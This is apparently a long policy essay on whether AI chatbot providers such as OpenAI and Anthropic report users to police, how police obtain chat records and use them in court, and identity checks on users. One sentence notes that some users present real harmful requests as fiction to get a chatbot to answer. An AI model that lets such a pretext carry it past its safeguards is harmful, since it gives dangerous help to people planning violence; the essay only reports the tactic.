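Tumbler Ridge is the obvious argument for reporting more users. Reviewers had identified the attacker but banned her without telling the police. An attacker who goes unreported can kill eight people, as this one did, whereas a false alarm may take up an afternoon of police time.

Each time a provider lowers its threshold for referring users to the police, it finds fewer additional attackers. As an invented example, suppose that OpenAI refers 800 people a year, 80 of whom are dangerous. It then lowers the threshold, refers 8,000 and finds 40 more. The wider referrals also add 7,160 false alarms, or 179 for each additional dangerous person. Many people would accept that if a false alarm meant a polite conversation on the doorstep, but far fewer would if it meant armed officers at the home of someone who is mentally ill, or 54 days in jail. The right threshold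 therefore depends partly on what the police do with a referral. The provider cannot control that, and may not even know it when the user lives abroad.

Police capacity is a weaker objection than it may seem. Alexander Rawle of YouTube told the Southport Inquiry, which is examining the murder of three girls at a dance class in northern England in 2024, that police would be "inundated" if the platform reported all the hate speech it removes, according to LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*. Nicholas Moss, the inquiry's barrister, sounded doubtful. Rawle is probably right about hate speech, because there is so much of it, but OpenAI is sending only about two threat referrals a day to police forces worldwide. Even ten times as many would be a small number for most countries, provided that reviewers filtered out fiction and jokes first.

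Privacy is a more serious objection. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend, including violent thoughts they will never act on. If they expect a company to pass these on, some will stop sharing them. That would also reduce safety, because the chatbot might have persuaded them to calm down or seek help, and nobody gets a warning from a person who goes quiet or moves to an open-weight model. Nobody knows how many users would react this way. OpenAI accepted this kind of reasoning when it decided not to report self-harm cases to the police. The case for not reporting is weaker when somebody else is in danger, because that person never agreed to take the risk.

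Providers can also act without involving the police. Under safeguards that OpenAI announced on 30 October, ChatGPT can end a chat with someone who seems fixated on violence, and the company may pause an account after several such chats, CNA reported. If the user is a teenager, OpenAI plans to tell the parents about the pause. Parents can take away a car key or lock up a gun without proving a crime, but some might do nothing or be in danger themselves.

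On balance, OpenAI's move away from requiring a target, means and timing looks right. Van Rootselaar's case shows what the stricter rule could miss, and 200 referrals in three months does not seem like an overwhelming number. Lowering the threshold much further would be unwise until OpenAI or the police publish the outcomes of the existing referrals.

### Laws that could make referral compulsory

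European Union law may already require AI providers to report some users. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to inform the authorities promptly if they learn of anything that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. This standard seems lower than OpenAI's because the crime only has to be likely, not imminent.

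It is less clear whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosting. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025*, which its Irish subsidiary published, cites Articles 15 and 24 of the same act. Article 24 applies to online platforms, which the act treats as a type of hosting service. OpenAI therefore seems to accept that at least part of what it offers in Europe falls under these rules, but that part could be more public than private chats, such as a search function or chatbots that users share with each other.

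In Canada, federal privacy law lets a company go to the police on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that someone is about to commit a crime. It is debatable whether what OpenAI had seen by June 2025 met that test. After the killings, the ministers obtained promises from OpenAI, but the company can revise them whenever it likes.

California has come closest among the American states to imposing a legal duty to report users to the police, but its law falls well short of that. SB 53, its 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, and to alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours if one poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law is about catastrophes such as the theft of a dangerous model or a developer losing control of one, so it would not normally cover a single user planning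 a school shooting.

A court may create a duty before a legislature does. British Columbia and the local school board filed their suit against OpenAI on 21 September 2026 under California law. It rests on a duty to warn the police that no court has ever applied to an AI company (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). In the best-known Californian precedent, *Tarasoff* (1976), the state's supreme court held that a therapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. A chatbot company may have only an email address and a transcript, whereas a therapist has met the patient, knows his name and is trained to judge whether he means it. Courts have also tended to limit the therapist's duty to victims whom the therapist could identify. If a judge applied that limit to chatbots, the legal duty would be narrower than OpenAI's current policy, which no longer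 requires the user to have named a target.

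## How police obtain chat records, and what the records prove

A threat referral or a CyberTipline report gives the police a lead and sometimes part of a conversation. To build a case, they usually need the full conversation, the account holder's name, and evidence of who was typing. They can get these from the suspect's devices or from the provider.

### Where the records come from

The table lists the main ways police obtain chat records. The rows after the first are based on OpenAI's policy on government requests, which took effect on 1 January (OpenAI, 2026).

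| Route | What police get | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect's phone or computer | Chats still on the device, screenshots, signs of who was using it | Consent or, normally, a search warrant; nothing from the provider |
| Demand for account data | Details such as name, email address and payments | A subpoena, court order or warrant |
| Demand for conversations | Prompts, replies and uploaded files | A search warrant or its equivalent |
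| Preservation request | Nothing yet; OpenAI keeps the records for 90 days, and for another 90 if asked | A valid request, without a judge's approval |
| Emergency request | Data that OpenAI believes is necessary to prevent death or serious injury | An account of the danger, of how the data would help, and of why there is no time for legal process |
| Request from abroad | The same kinds of data | Often a request between governments, leading to an American or Irish order |

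Lewis-Payne, the Omaha bank robber, let investigators look through his phone. American police normally need a warrant to search a phone without consent, even after an arrest. A phone can be better evidence than the provider's records because it links the chats to the person carrying it. The provider also doesn't know about the search, so it can't warn the user. But a suspect can delete chats, and Staeves and colleagues found that investigators often don't know which traces of AI use to look for. Outside companies that track an app's users may still hold data that others have deleted.

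A subpoena is the easiest legal demand to obtain, since a prosecutor can usually issue one through a grand jury without a judge's approval. A warrant requires a judge to find probable cause to believe that the records contain evidence of a crime. OpenAI also asks that each demand identify the account unambiguously, list the kinds of records sought and state a time period. It hands over only the records specified in the demand.

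OpenAI requires a warrant before it gives police the content of conversations, and the law may require one too, depending on whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that it does and that police therefore need a warrant for both prompts and replies. She points out that courts have treated the exchange between a browser and a website as an electronic communication for more than 20 years, even though only a computer is at the other end.

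Federal agents seem to agree with Pfefferkorn, at least in practice. One cited the act in applying for a warrant to OpenAI, though she admits he may have copied the wording from a template. The FBI also used a warrant to get a known suspect's prompts from xAI, whose policy mentions subpoenas and court orders as well as warrants. Without the act, a company with a policy like that might be more willing to release conversations in response to a subpoena.

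OpenAI tells users about a government demand for their data before disclosing it, unless the law forbids it or there are exceptional circumstances, such as danger to someone. Investigators who don't want a suspect to know about the demand therefore usually need a nondisclosure order. Once the order expires, OpenAI informs the user.

Foreign police often wait longer. OpenAI serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish subsidiary, which requires an order under Irish law. A German detective who wants a German user's chats may have to ask the Irish authorities to obtain one. For users elsewhere, OpenAI's American company sometimes accepts a foreign order directly. Otherwise the request goes through a treaty or another arrangement between governments, which can take months. Since August 2026, an EU regulation on electronic evidence has let authorities in one member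 state send orders straight to a provider's office in another. The regulation could save the German detective time if it covers chatbots.

### How often governments ask

Governments made 37 requests to OpenAI in the first half of 2024 and 794 in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. In the table below, the number after each slash is how many requests led OpenAI to disclose data. The table omits the first half of 2025, and the 2026 row gives only the number of requests.

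| Period | Account data | Conversations | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 29 / 18 | 8 / 6 | 0 / 0 |
| July–December 2024 | 57 / 43 | 13 / 10 | 1 / 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 / 146 | 75 / 62 | 10 / 1 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

Across the first three rows, OpenAI disclosed data in about two-thirds of the requests for account details and four-fifths of those for conversations. Judges normally review requests for conversations before OpenAI receives them, which may weed out weak ones. Some requests may have produced no data because the person had no account.

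OpenAI released data in response to only one of ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025, yet it made over 200 threat referrals on its own initiative in one quarter of 2026. OpenAI gives no reasons, but perhaps the police could not show that the danger was real or that the data would help.

These totals are a poor guide to the number of offenders. Police may also want the chats of a murder victim, a missing teenager or a witness, and OpenAI does not count those requests separately from requests about suspects. One request can also cover several accounts. In the second half of 2024, OpenAI received 71 requests and disclosed data from 132 accounts. The totals also exclude US national security demands, which the law allows companies to publish only in broad ranges. OpenAI's range for the second half of 2025 was 0 to 249.

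Even so, government requests are far fewer than reports and bans. OpenAI sent NCMEC about 160 CyberTipline reports for every government request it received in the first half of 2026, partly because a report may already contain enough for police to start work without asking OpenAI for more.

Anthropic received far fewer requests. In the second half of 2025, it received two demands for conversations and provided data both times. It also received 20 demands for account details and provided data in seven cases. It received seven requests to preserve records and no emergency requests. Anthropic reported no requests of any kind for the first half of 2025. Its transparency hub, last updated on 23 July, had no figures for 2026.

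The 2025 requests concerned at most 92 accounts, counting preservation requests and assuming that no two requests covered the same account. Even if all 92 were among the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse, police had made no ordinary legal demand for the records of most of the 832 by the end of 2025. Later requests, national security orders and Anthropic's own sharing with governments could cover some of the remaining accounts. Otherwise, hundreds of people whom Anthropic suspected of preparing or carrying out attacks lost their accounts without police ever examining the records.

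### Finding a user from a prompt

According to heise online's *Precedent*, Homeland Security Investigations, a federal police agency, had been looking since 2019 for whoever ran at least 15 child abuse forums on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides its users' locations. An undercover agent began talking to an administrator, who mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and replies.

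According to Cybersecurity News' *DHS Asks OpenAI To Share Information on ChatGPT Prompts Used By Users*, the user asked in one prompt what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* noted that the prompts appear to have been unrelated to the alleged crimes. They were useful because very few people, probably only one, would have had those exact exchanges with ChatGPT.

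The agents included two prompts and the replies to them in a sworn statement and applied for a warrant. They asked OpenAI for the names and addresses on the matching account, any payment data and the user's other conversations. OpenAI provided a spreadsheet, whose contents nobody has made public. When the court in Maine unsealed the papers in October 2025, Brewster (2025), in *USA*, called the warrant the first known federal search warrant for user data from OpenAI.

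By then the government had arrested and charged a suspect. It is unclear how much the spreadsheet helped identify him, and what he told the undercover agent about his life may have mattered more. As of October 2025, his case is in the "charged and in custody" category, and the allegations are unproven.

Police usually start with a suspect and look for evidence, but here they started with a piece of text and asked who wrote it. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) calls this a "reverse prompt warrant". Pfefferkorn thinks this one was properly limited, because the agents already had good reason to suspect the user and the long replies made a false match very unlikely. She objects to warrants that cover people nobody suspects. For example, a demand for everyone who googled a street address might identify an arsonist, but also party guests and a pizza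 delivery driver.

OpenAI's policy seems to rule out such a sweep, since a request has to identify the account or accounts unambiguously. But the Maine case suggests that OpenAI can find an account from the text of a chat, and it could presumably find many accounts the same way. Demand for such searches can grow quickly, as it did at Google. Warrants for the phones near a crime scene grew to over a quarter of all the American warrants Google received, until it changed how it stored location data and could no longer comply.

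Those location warrants reached the Supreme Court in *Chatrie*. Before the justices heard argument, Pfefferkorn predicted that the ruling would not settle the question for AI, because the losing side would argue that prompts are different. A sensible rule would require text so distinctive that it points to one account, plus independent grounds to suspect that account's user. The Sherlock Holmes warrant meets that test, but a demand for a list of everyone who asked how to pick a lock would not.

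### The Palisades fire chats

On 20 November 2026, a federal jury convicted Jonathan Rinderknecht of starting a blaze on 1 January 2025 that later became the Palisades fire, which killed 12 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Palisades arson retrial ends with conviction* (2026). An earlier jury had split 10 to 2 in favour of acquittal in June. Prosecutors used his ChatGPT records as a clue to what he was doing the night the blaze started and as evidence of his state of mind.

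The sworn statement attached to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) gives the timeline. A camera first picked up the fire at 12.12 a.m. Rinderknecht tried the emergency number several times before getting through at about 12.17. During that call, he typed a question into ChatGPT on his phone, asking whether you are at fault if your cigarettes start a fire. ChatGPT answered yes and explained why.

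Prosecutors argued that he was building an alibi. He had also recorded his phone's screen during the emergency calls and the ChatGPT query, according to América TeVé's *Declaran juicio nulo tras punto muerto del jurado en caso de incendio*. But a man who feared he had dropped a lit cigarette could have asked the same question. Dropping it would have been careless, but the charge required him to have acted maliciously. An innocent witness who worried about being blamed could also have asked it.

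The chat did not show which of these was true, so investigators had to rule out a cigarette with other evidence. They thought the weather and the speed at which the fire grew fitted an open flame better than a smouldering butt. Location data also contradicted Rinderknecht's claim that he first saw the fire from well down the trail.

The evidence about his state of mind went back much further. Fakty's *Зображення з ChatGPT допомогло знайти палія у Каліфорнії* (2025) describes how, in July 2024, he asked for a picture of a burning forest, a fleeing crowd, and rich people behind a gate watching the world burn. He also told the chatbot that burning a Bible had felt wonderful. Investigators went through thousands of conversations, in which he used ChatGPT much like a diary and once asked why he was angry all the time.

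At least one juror in the first trial thought that this proved nothing. She talked to ChatGPT all the time herself and was angry that prosecutors treated the defendant's use of it as a character flaw, Thubron (2026) reported in *Prosecutors used a man's ChatGPT logs to try to link him*. In the retrial, prosecutors relied more on location data and fire experts than on his anger at the rich, according to IBTimes UK's *Man Who Asked ChatGPT About Cigarette Fire Liability Convicted in Palisades Fire*.

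Several things besides the chats and the location data may help explain why prosecutors won a conviction at the second trial but not the first. By the second trial, they had dropped one of the three original counts and narrowed another, and the judge told the jury to ignore how well the fire department had done its job. Some jurors at the first trial also had doubts unrelated to the chats, including whether a fire could smoulder underground for six days. In CBS News' *Jonathan Rinderknecht found guilty in Palisades Fire case*, one man on the second jury said he began by thinking Rinderknecht was innocent and changed his mind after almost two days of going over the evidence.

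Rinderknecht has been convicted and faces 5 to 40 years in prison. The judge has set sentencing for 17 March 2027. ChatGPT played at most an incidental part in the crime, unless the alibi theory is right and he used it to try to hide what he had done.

### Admitting and disputing chat evidence

American courts generally allow prosecutors to use a defendant's own words against him. Prosecutors can therefore show a jury his prompts, much as they would his text messages or diary entries, once they offer enough evidence that he wrote them. A judge can exclude a prompt if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence. Federal rules also forbid using prompts to argue that a defendant has a bad character and acted in keeping with it, but they allow the same prompts as proof of motive, intent or planning.

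Rinderknecht's lawyer, Steve Haney, drew a similar distinction when he asked jurors to treat his client's angry texts as "evidence of the man, not evidence of the act". The objection applies at least as strongly to months of chats with a bot, because someone who confides in ChatGPT several times a week will leave a record of many bad moods, and a prosecutor can pick out the worst ones.

Curiosity is a good explanation for a single, general question about crime. It becomes harder to believe when the questions closely match what later happened, for instance by naming the same building or weapon. Timing matters too, but even a prompt typed minutes after a fire began can have an innocent reading, as the cigarette question does.

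Defendants can also say that they were writing fiction. The picture Rinderknecht asked for could pass as a political cartoon. Investigators can look for drafts, characters or earlier work on the same story. Finding none would weaken the claim but not disprove it, since many people start stories they never finish. But some users present a real request as fiction because they hope the chatbot will then answer it.

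Account data show who registered or paid for an account, but someone else may have typed the messages. A couple may share a subscription, or a thief may have bought somebody's password. If a suspect blames another user, police can respond with evidence from the device. In Rinderknecht's case, someone typed the question on his phone while he was using it to report the fire, so it would be hard to blame anyone else.

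The Brazilian farmer's lawyer complained that the chatbot's replies were missing, but their absence can also help a defendant. The replies might have shown that the chatbot refused and urged him to get help, and that he kept asking. An American warrant can cover both sides of a conversation. If prosecutors present only part of a statement, the defendant can ask the court to admit other parts that fairness requires.

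### Privilege and privacy

Sam Altman has called for an "AI privilege", saying in a post quoted by Willison that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. American courts have not recognised one. In *United States v. Heppner*, a fraud case in New York, FBI agents searching Heppner's home seized documents he had made with Claude while preparing his defence. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in February 2026 that the documents were not privileged because Claude is not a lawyer, Heppner had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality under Anthropic's privacy policy, and his lawyers had not told him to use Claude. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged.

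In the same month, a magistrate judge in Michigan ruled in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a civil case, that the other side had no right to see the ChatGPT material of a woman who was representing herself. He treated it as her own preparation for the lawsuit. The two decisions can be reconciled, because Warner was doing the work a lawyer would have done, while Heppner had lawyers and acted without their instructions.

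Neither decision would help someone who asked a chatbot how to commit a crime, because even a client talking to a lawyer loses the privilege if he is seeking help with a future crime or fraud. A privilege modelled on the one for psychotherapists would change more, since it might have kept Rinderknecht's diary-like chats from the jury, though it would probably be less useful for a question about cigarettes.

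Privacy objections also arise in civil cases, where the users have done nothing to attract attention. In November 2025, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million anonymised chat logs to newspapers suing it over copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). OpenAI objected in *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) that people entrust it with sensitive conversations. Earlier that year, a court had also required the company to keep consumer chats indefinitely, an obligation that ended on 26 September, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025).

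Police can demand whatever a provider stores in readable form, so Jen Lynch, a digital rights lawyer whom Pfefferkorn quotes, wants AI companies to limit what they collect. Pfefferkorn worries about warrants aimed at protesters or people seeking abortions, and about gag orders that leave users unable to object. Keeping less data would protect those people better than a promise to fight each demand. But it would also destroy evidence, including replies that might help a defendant. If OpenAI had erased the Tumbler Ridge attacker's first account a month after banning it, nobody could have checked after the killings what its reviewers had seen.

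## Whether providers know who their users are

Police can demand the name on a chatbot account, but nobody has checked the name on most accounts. According to OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company collects a user's name, contact details, date of birth and payment information. It also logs the network address, device and time of each request. Users enter their own names and dates of birth, so false ones may go unnoticed. OpenAI treats identity checks as a separate step and uses outside firms for them. It may keep an account's data after a ban to guard against further abuse.

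### From account data to a person

Most of these details lead to a person only with another company's help.

| What the provider holds | Where it can lead | What breaks the trail |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | The email company's records, such as a recovery phone number | A throwaway address |
| Phone number | The phone company's customer | A rented number, or a prepaid card bought without identification |
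| Payment card | The bank, which has usually checked its customer's documents | A stolen card, or a free account |
| Network address and time | The internet company's customer at that moment | A service that hides the address, or someone else's connection |
| Device identifiers | Other accounts on the same phone or computer | A separate device for each account |

If an AI provider's log shows when a request was made and from which network address, police can ask the internet company which customer had that address at the time. They will usually get the name of whoever pays the household's internet bill, who may not be the person who typed the request.

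Finding a known person's account can be harder than identifying the person behind a known account. OpenAI warns lawyers in civil cases that it may be unable to find an account from a name, network address, street address or phone number alone, though an email address works better.

In a San Francisco case, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized audio recorder on 30 September 2026 behind a television in a conference room that executives used. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at the company, on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with illegally intercepting conversations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026).

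Some of the evidence comes from a chatbot account that prosecutors associate with Alfozan's wife. In the week before the discovery, someone used it to ask how to build, hide and remotely access a recorder. Many of the account's identifying details matched those on Alfozan's own, according to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Mỹ bắt kỹ sư Saudi Arabia bị cáo buộc do thám*. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company* reports that the prompts also mentioned the recorder's MAC address, which identifies a piece of network hardware.

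The matching details would prove little on their own, because a married couple may well share an internet connection, a home address and a card. The MAC address is better evidence because it connects whoever was typing to the device in the office. The company's cameras allegedly filmed Alfozan looking behind the television on 5 October, which connects him to the room. His lawyer denies any foreign subterfuge, and the allegations are unproven. Nobody has publicly named the chatbot, and the press accounts don't mention an identity document.

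Sometimes investigators hardly need the account data. The suspect in the Sherlock Holmes case had mentioned in chats that he had lived in Germany for seven years and that his father had served in Afghanistan. heise online concludes that the agents did not rely on OpenAI's spreadsheet to identify him. Gizmodo reports that they never asked OpenAI for identifying information because they thought they already knew who he was. Cybersecurity News's account of the warrant conflicts with Gizmodo's report.

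### How offenders break the link

According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT Accounts Used by Russian, Iranian, and Chinese Hacker Groups* (2025), a Russian-speaking malware developer, or perhaps a group, signed up with temporary email addresses and used each account for a single conversation to make one small improvement to the code before abandoning the account. This left OpenAI very little to trace, but the company still linked the accounts and banned them. A provider can evidently recognise one operator's work across many accounts without knowing the operator's name.

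When someone buys a stolen account, the provider still has the original owner's details. Axios' *OpenAI gives users option to ditch passwords* (2026) reports that researchers found alleged logins for 20 million ChatGPT accounts circulating online. If police trace the payment card on one of those accounts, they will reach the victim of the theft. Criminals also steal API keys, which let a company's software send requests to a model. The company is then billed for the criminals' requests and suspected of making them.

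Resellers can hide users from AI providers without stealing access. A business may offer its own chatbot to thousands of people and pass all their requests to OpenAI through one API account. OpenAI then knows the business, but may not know which customer wrote a prompt. Police have to ask the reseller who did, and it will have nothing useful to give them if it takes anonymous payments and keeps no logs.

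Even when a provider knows a user's real name, that user may not be the person who should be held to account. OpenAI banned a network of scam accounts that probably operated from Cambodia's Preah Sihanouk province. Some of the chats suggested that people working there were being held against their will, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI reveals how criminals used ChatGPT to run scams* (2026). The person using an account there may be a trafficking victim working for someone who profits from the scams without ever opening an account.

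### The identity checks now in use

OpenAI and Anthropic both ask some users for official documents. They rely on the same outside company, Persona, to collect them.

| Scheme | Who is checked | What they show | Who holds the images | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's organisation verification | Organisations that use its API, and people acting for them | Business records, a physical photo ID or both; sometimes a selfie | Persona | Certain models, features and products |
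| OpenAI's Daybreak, its trusted-access scheme for cyber work | Individual security researchers; companies usually apply separately | A government ID, with further checks on the person and device | Persona | Models that refuse fewer security requests |
| Anthropic's identity verification | Users whom Anthropic prompts, and some businesses | A physical photo ID and sometimes a live selfie; businesses add a registration number | Persona, with access for Anthropic | "Certain capabilities", which Anthropic does not list |

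OpenAI launched the first scheme in April 2025, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported. Under the current rules in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a person can verify only one account or organisation. Applicants whom OpenAI rejects keep their existing access. The analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew (2025) that the scheme verified organisations, not their individual users, so it doesn't solve the reseller problem.

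According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, the company occasionally asks ordinary users, too, for a copy of a government ID to confirm that they are eligible to use its services, and it allows no exceptions.

Daybreak grew out of a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Applicants go through the kind of know-your-customer screening that banks use, and OpenAI also looks at signals such as the health of their device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Individual members also need a paid plan and a hardware security key, a small device for logging in. OpenAI gave existing members until 1 October 2026 to comply.

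Members of the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, get fewer refusals from two of the GPT-6 models. OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards on its flagship, Astra, unless the user is approved for the higher tier, Red.

The document check connects a real person to the account when they apply, and the key makes it much harder for anyone who steals the password to use the account later. Neither stops an approved researcher from lending the key to a friend. The document check has also gone wrong at least once, when OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from some Blue accounts and asked the holders to apply again. OpenAI did not say whether the fault had let in people who should have failed.

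Anthropic's help page on identity verification dates from 13 April 2026, according to Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, a saved comparison of two versions. By the 21 June version, the company had reworded its instructions for appealing a ban, and by August it had added checks on businesses. It may ask for documents when someone tries to use certain capabilities, or as part of "routine platform integrity checks", a phrase that seems broad enough to cover suspicious-looking accounts.

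Persona holds the ID and selfie, but Anthropic's staff can open the records when needed, such as to review an appeal. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* allows disclosure in response to valid legal process. Police could therefore obtain a passport photograph, as well as a self-reported name, for a user who has been through the check.

IT Brew's 2025 comparison mentioned no similar document check at Google or Microsoft. Google gave companies administrative controls over its Gemini app, and Microsoft could connect access to an employer's login system. The employer can then usually tell which employee was using the model, even if Microsoft has never checked that person's identity documents.

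### What the law requires

The United States came closest to a general rule in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal was about renting computers, so it would not have covered someone chatting with ChatGPT.

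The Biden administration left office a year later without issuing a final rule. President Trump then revoked the 2023 order that created the reporting duty. The identity checks rest on a different order, which Trump signed in January 2021, so his administration could still adopt them, but it does not appear to have issued a final rule. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train the most advanced models. The governor vetoed the bill.

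China's 2023 rules on "deep synthesis", which cover software that generates text, images and voices, require providers to verify users' real identities, for example through a mobile number or an identity card number. Providers may not let unverified users publish material through the service. Chinese phone companies must also register each customer's real name, so a mobile number can normally be traced to a named person, although criminals can rent or borrow numbers.

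Recent American proposals are mostly about users' age. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill, would require chatbot users to use a government ID, a face scan or financial records to prove that they are adults. A committee approved it 22–0 in spring 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is GUARD Act?* (2026). McConvey's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots* (2026) reports that California has passed laws that extend age checks to AI chatbots.

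An age check may not help the police, because a company can confirm that someone is over 18 without keeping a record of their name. Privacy campaigners would prefer that companies keep no such record. No American statute in force appears to require providers to identify the people who use their most powerful models, so OpenAI and Anthropic can change or drop their checks at any time.

### Whether accountability depends on a document

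Anthropic opens its help page with the claim that "being responsible with powerful technology starts with knowing who is using it". Several recent arrests are evidence against this claim if "knowing" means holding a verified identity document.

A Claude user who called herself "Carli" wrote on 26 September 2026 that she would shoot up a Florida sheriff's office. Anthropic reported her, and police arrested her at home. Court records list a felony charge dated 30 September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office*. Gulf News' *He told AI he wanted to kill his wife* reports that Anthropic's alerts also led police to a man in northern Israel and another in South Korea.

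OpenAI reported a Florida user, Darren Zhou, to the FBI over threats to kill his former girlfriend. After she blocked his number, he had messaged her from numbers generated by an app, according to Hindustan Times' *Goldman analyst arrested after telling ChatGPT he wanted to murder ex-girlfriend*. He later pleaded guilty.

The press reports on these cases don't mention any provider checking identity documents, and they don't explain exactly how police linked each account to a person. Ordinary account data may have been enough. But none of these people seems to have tried to hide from the provider, so their arrests are weak evidence of how easily police could find someone who did.

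Identity checks would probably matter more for crimes committed entirely online, because a malware developer in another country may leave nothing but account records, while a bank robber also walks past cameras. If every account required a different person's passport, the developer who used each account once would soon run out of passports or have to start paying for them.

A one-document, one-account rule could also make it harder for banned users to return. The Tumbler Ridge attacker opened a second ChatGPT account. According to Quartz (2026), xAI has sued a South Carolina man, Terry Wayne Harwood, alleging that he opened multiple Grok accounts while making sexual images of children. Police had arrested him five months before the lawsuit, so the suit isn't evidence that xAI identified him from its records. The rule might have slowed either of them down if it had applied to everyone and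 the provider could recognise a document from a banned account. OpenAI applies its rule only to people who go through verification, and many users never have to.

Checks may also deter people who would misuse a model only under a false name, but nobody seems to have measured this. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a case in which a document check identified an offender, or figures showing that abuse fell after the checks began. Anthropic's bans jumped in the half-year when it introduced its check, but only some users faced the check, so the jump doesn't show that it failed. A better test would compare how often banned users return with and without a document check.

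OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access* that its requirements are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Asking for a physical document and a live selfie should stop someone who has only a scan of a stolen passport, but it is much less useful against an accomplice who passes the check and hands over the account. North Korean workers have passed employers' identity checks with borrowed and stolen identities, even though employers have more chances than a chatbot company to notice that something is wrong.

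The checks also create risks for honest users. A 2025 breach at Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used, exposed customers' names, email addresses and device data, according to Axios. A thief who obtained passports and face scans could do more damage, because people can't change their faces. Breaches at several identity-checking companies have affected millions of people, according to DL News.

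In a policy quoted in the forum post *We need to talk about org verification*, Persona promises to destroy its scans of a user's facial geometry when verification ends or within three years of the user's last interaction with the company. Quick deletion protects users, but it could make it harder to recognise a banned person who returns with a new document. Critics also worry because Persona runs a platform for governments. Researchers whose work is described on longform.social found no confirmed flow of data from OpenAI's screening to government reports on suspicious transactions.

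Some people can't pass the checks, whatever their intentions. OpenAI and Anthropic both reject expired documents, temporary paper licences and digital IDs, and Daybreak isn't available in every region. OpenAI's help page warns that its staff can't override a result or give further details about it. In an unconfirmed account titled *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, one developer complained that Persona had confirmed his identity in August 2025 but OpenAI still denied him access, with no explanation or second attempt.

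The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* accepts identity checks for narrow purposes, such as early access to the most advanced systems, but opposes a broad legal requirement. It argues that regulators would struggle to separate risky security work from routine work, and that some companies would avoid security work altogether. It recommends that governments first try heavier penalties, better-funded enforcement and stronger computer security.

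Heavier penalties are the weakest of those alternatives, because they do little to deter someone who doesn't expect police to find him. The objection to a broad requirement is still a good one, because checking every chatbot user would mean collecting documents from hundreds of millions of people, mostly to find offenders whom police can often trace through a phone or a card, or who would borrow someone else's passport. Checks on people who want a model with fewer safeguards are easier to justify, because they affect far fewer people and those models could do more harm if misused.

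### Models that need no account

Providers' identity checks don't apply to people who run open-weight models on their own computers. The website that offers the files may log downloads, but anyone can copy the files and pass them on, and a download isn't evidence of a crime. The developer can't see the prompts or close an account, and has no conversations to hand over under a warrant. Stricter checks on hosted models could push some criminals towards open-weight ones.

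The largest open-weight models need more computing power than most people have at home, so a user may have to rent it. The cloud company then has the user's payment method and network address, even if it never looks at what the user does with the model. A rule like the 2024 proposal could therefore cover some users whom no chatbot provider can see. It would not cover anyone running a smaller model on a laptop. Police who seize that laptop may find the prompts on it, but they first have to find its owner by other means, such as the victim's bank records or a careless message.

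## Attackers who consulted chatbots before acts of violence

In the best-documented cases of people who consulted a chatbot before hurting someone, investigators had a suspect before they read the chats. Police rarely need an AI provider's help to identify the attacker in a stabbing or a bombing, because the attacker is often dead or in custody within hours. If not, witnesses, camera footage, phone records or blood may identify them.

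In the table below, "at least" means that a case may since have gone further, and a dash marks a detail that remains unconfirmed.

| Case | Date | What the person asked about | How the AI use came to light | Highest stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boy of 17, Singapore | Detained August 2024 | Wording for a pledge of allegiance to Islamic State | The security service described it after detaining him | Custody, without charge or trial |
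| Matthew Livelsberger, Las Vegas | 1 January 2025 | Explosives, ammunition and fireworks laws | Police announced it six days after the explosion | Died before any charge |
| Phoenix Ikner, Florida State University | 17 April 2025 | Weapons, the campus, and reactions to a shooting | OpenAI found the account after the attack; prosecutors later released the chats | Charged and in custody; trial set for 8 June 2027 |
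| Guy Bartkus, Palm Springs | 17 May 2025 | Explosives | Court papers in the case against his alleged supplier | Died before any charge |
| Daniel Park, the alleged supplier | Arrested June 2025 | No known chatbot use | – | Charged and in custody; died before trial |
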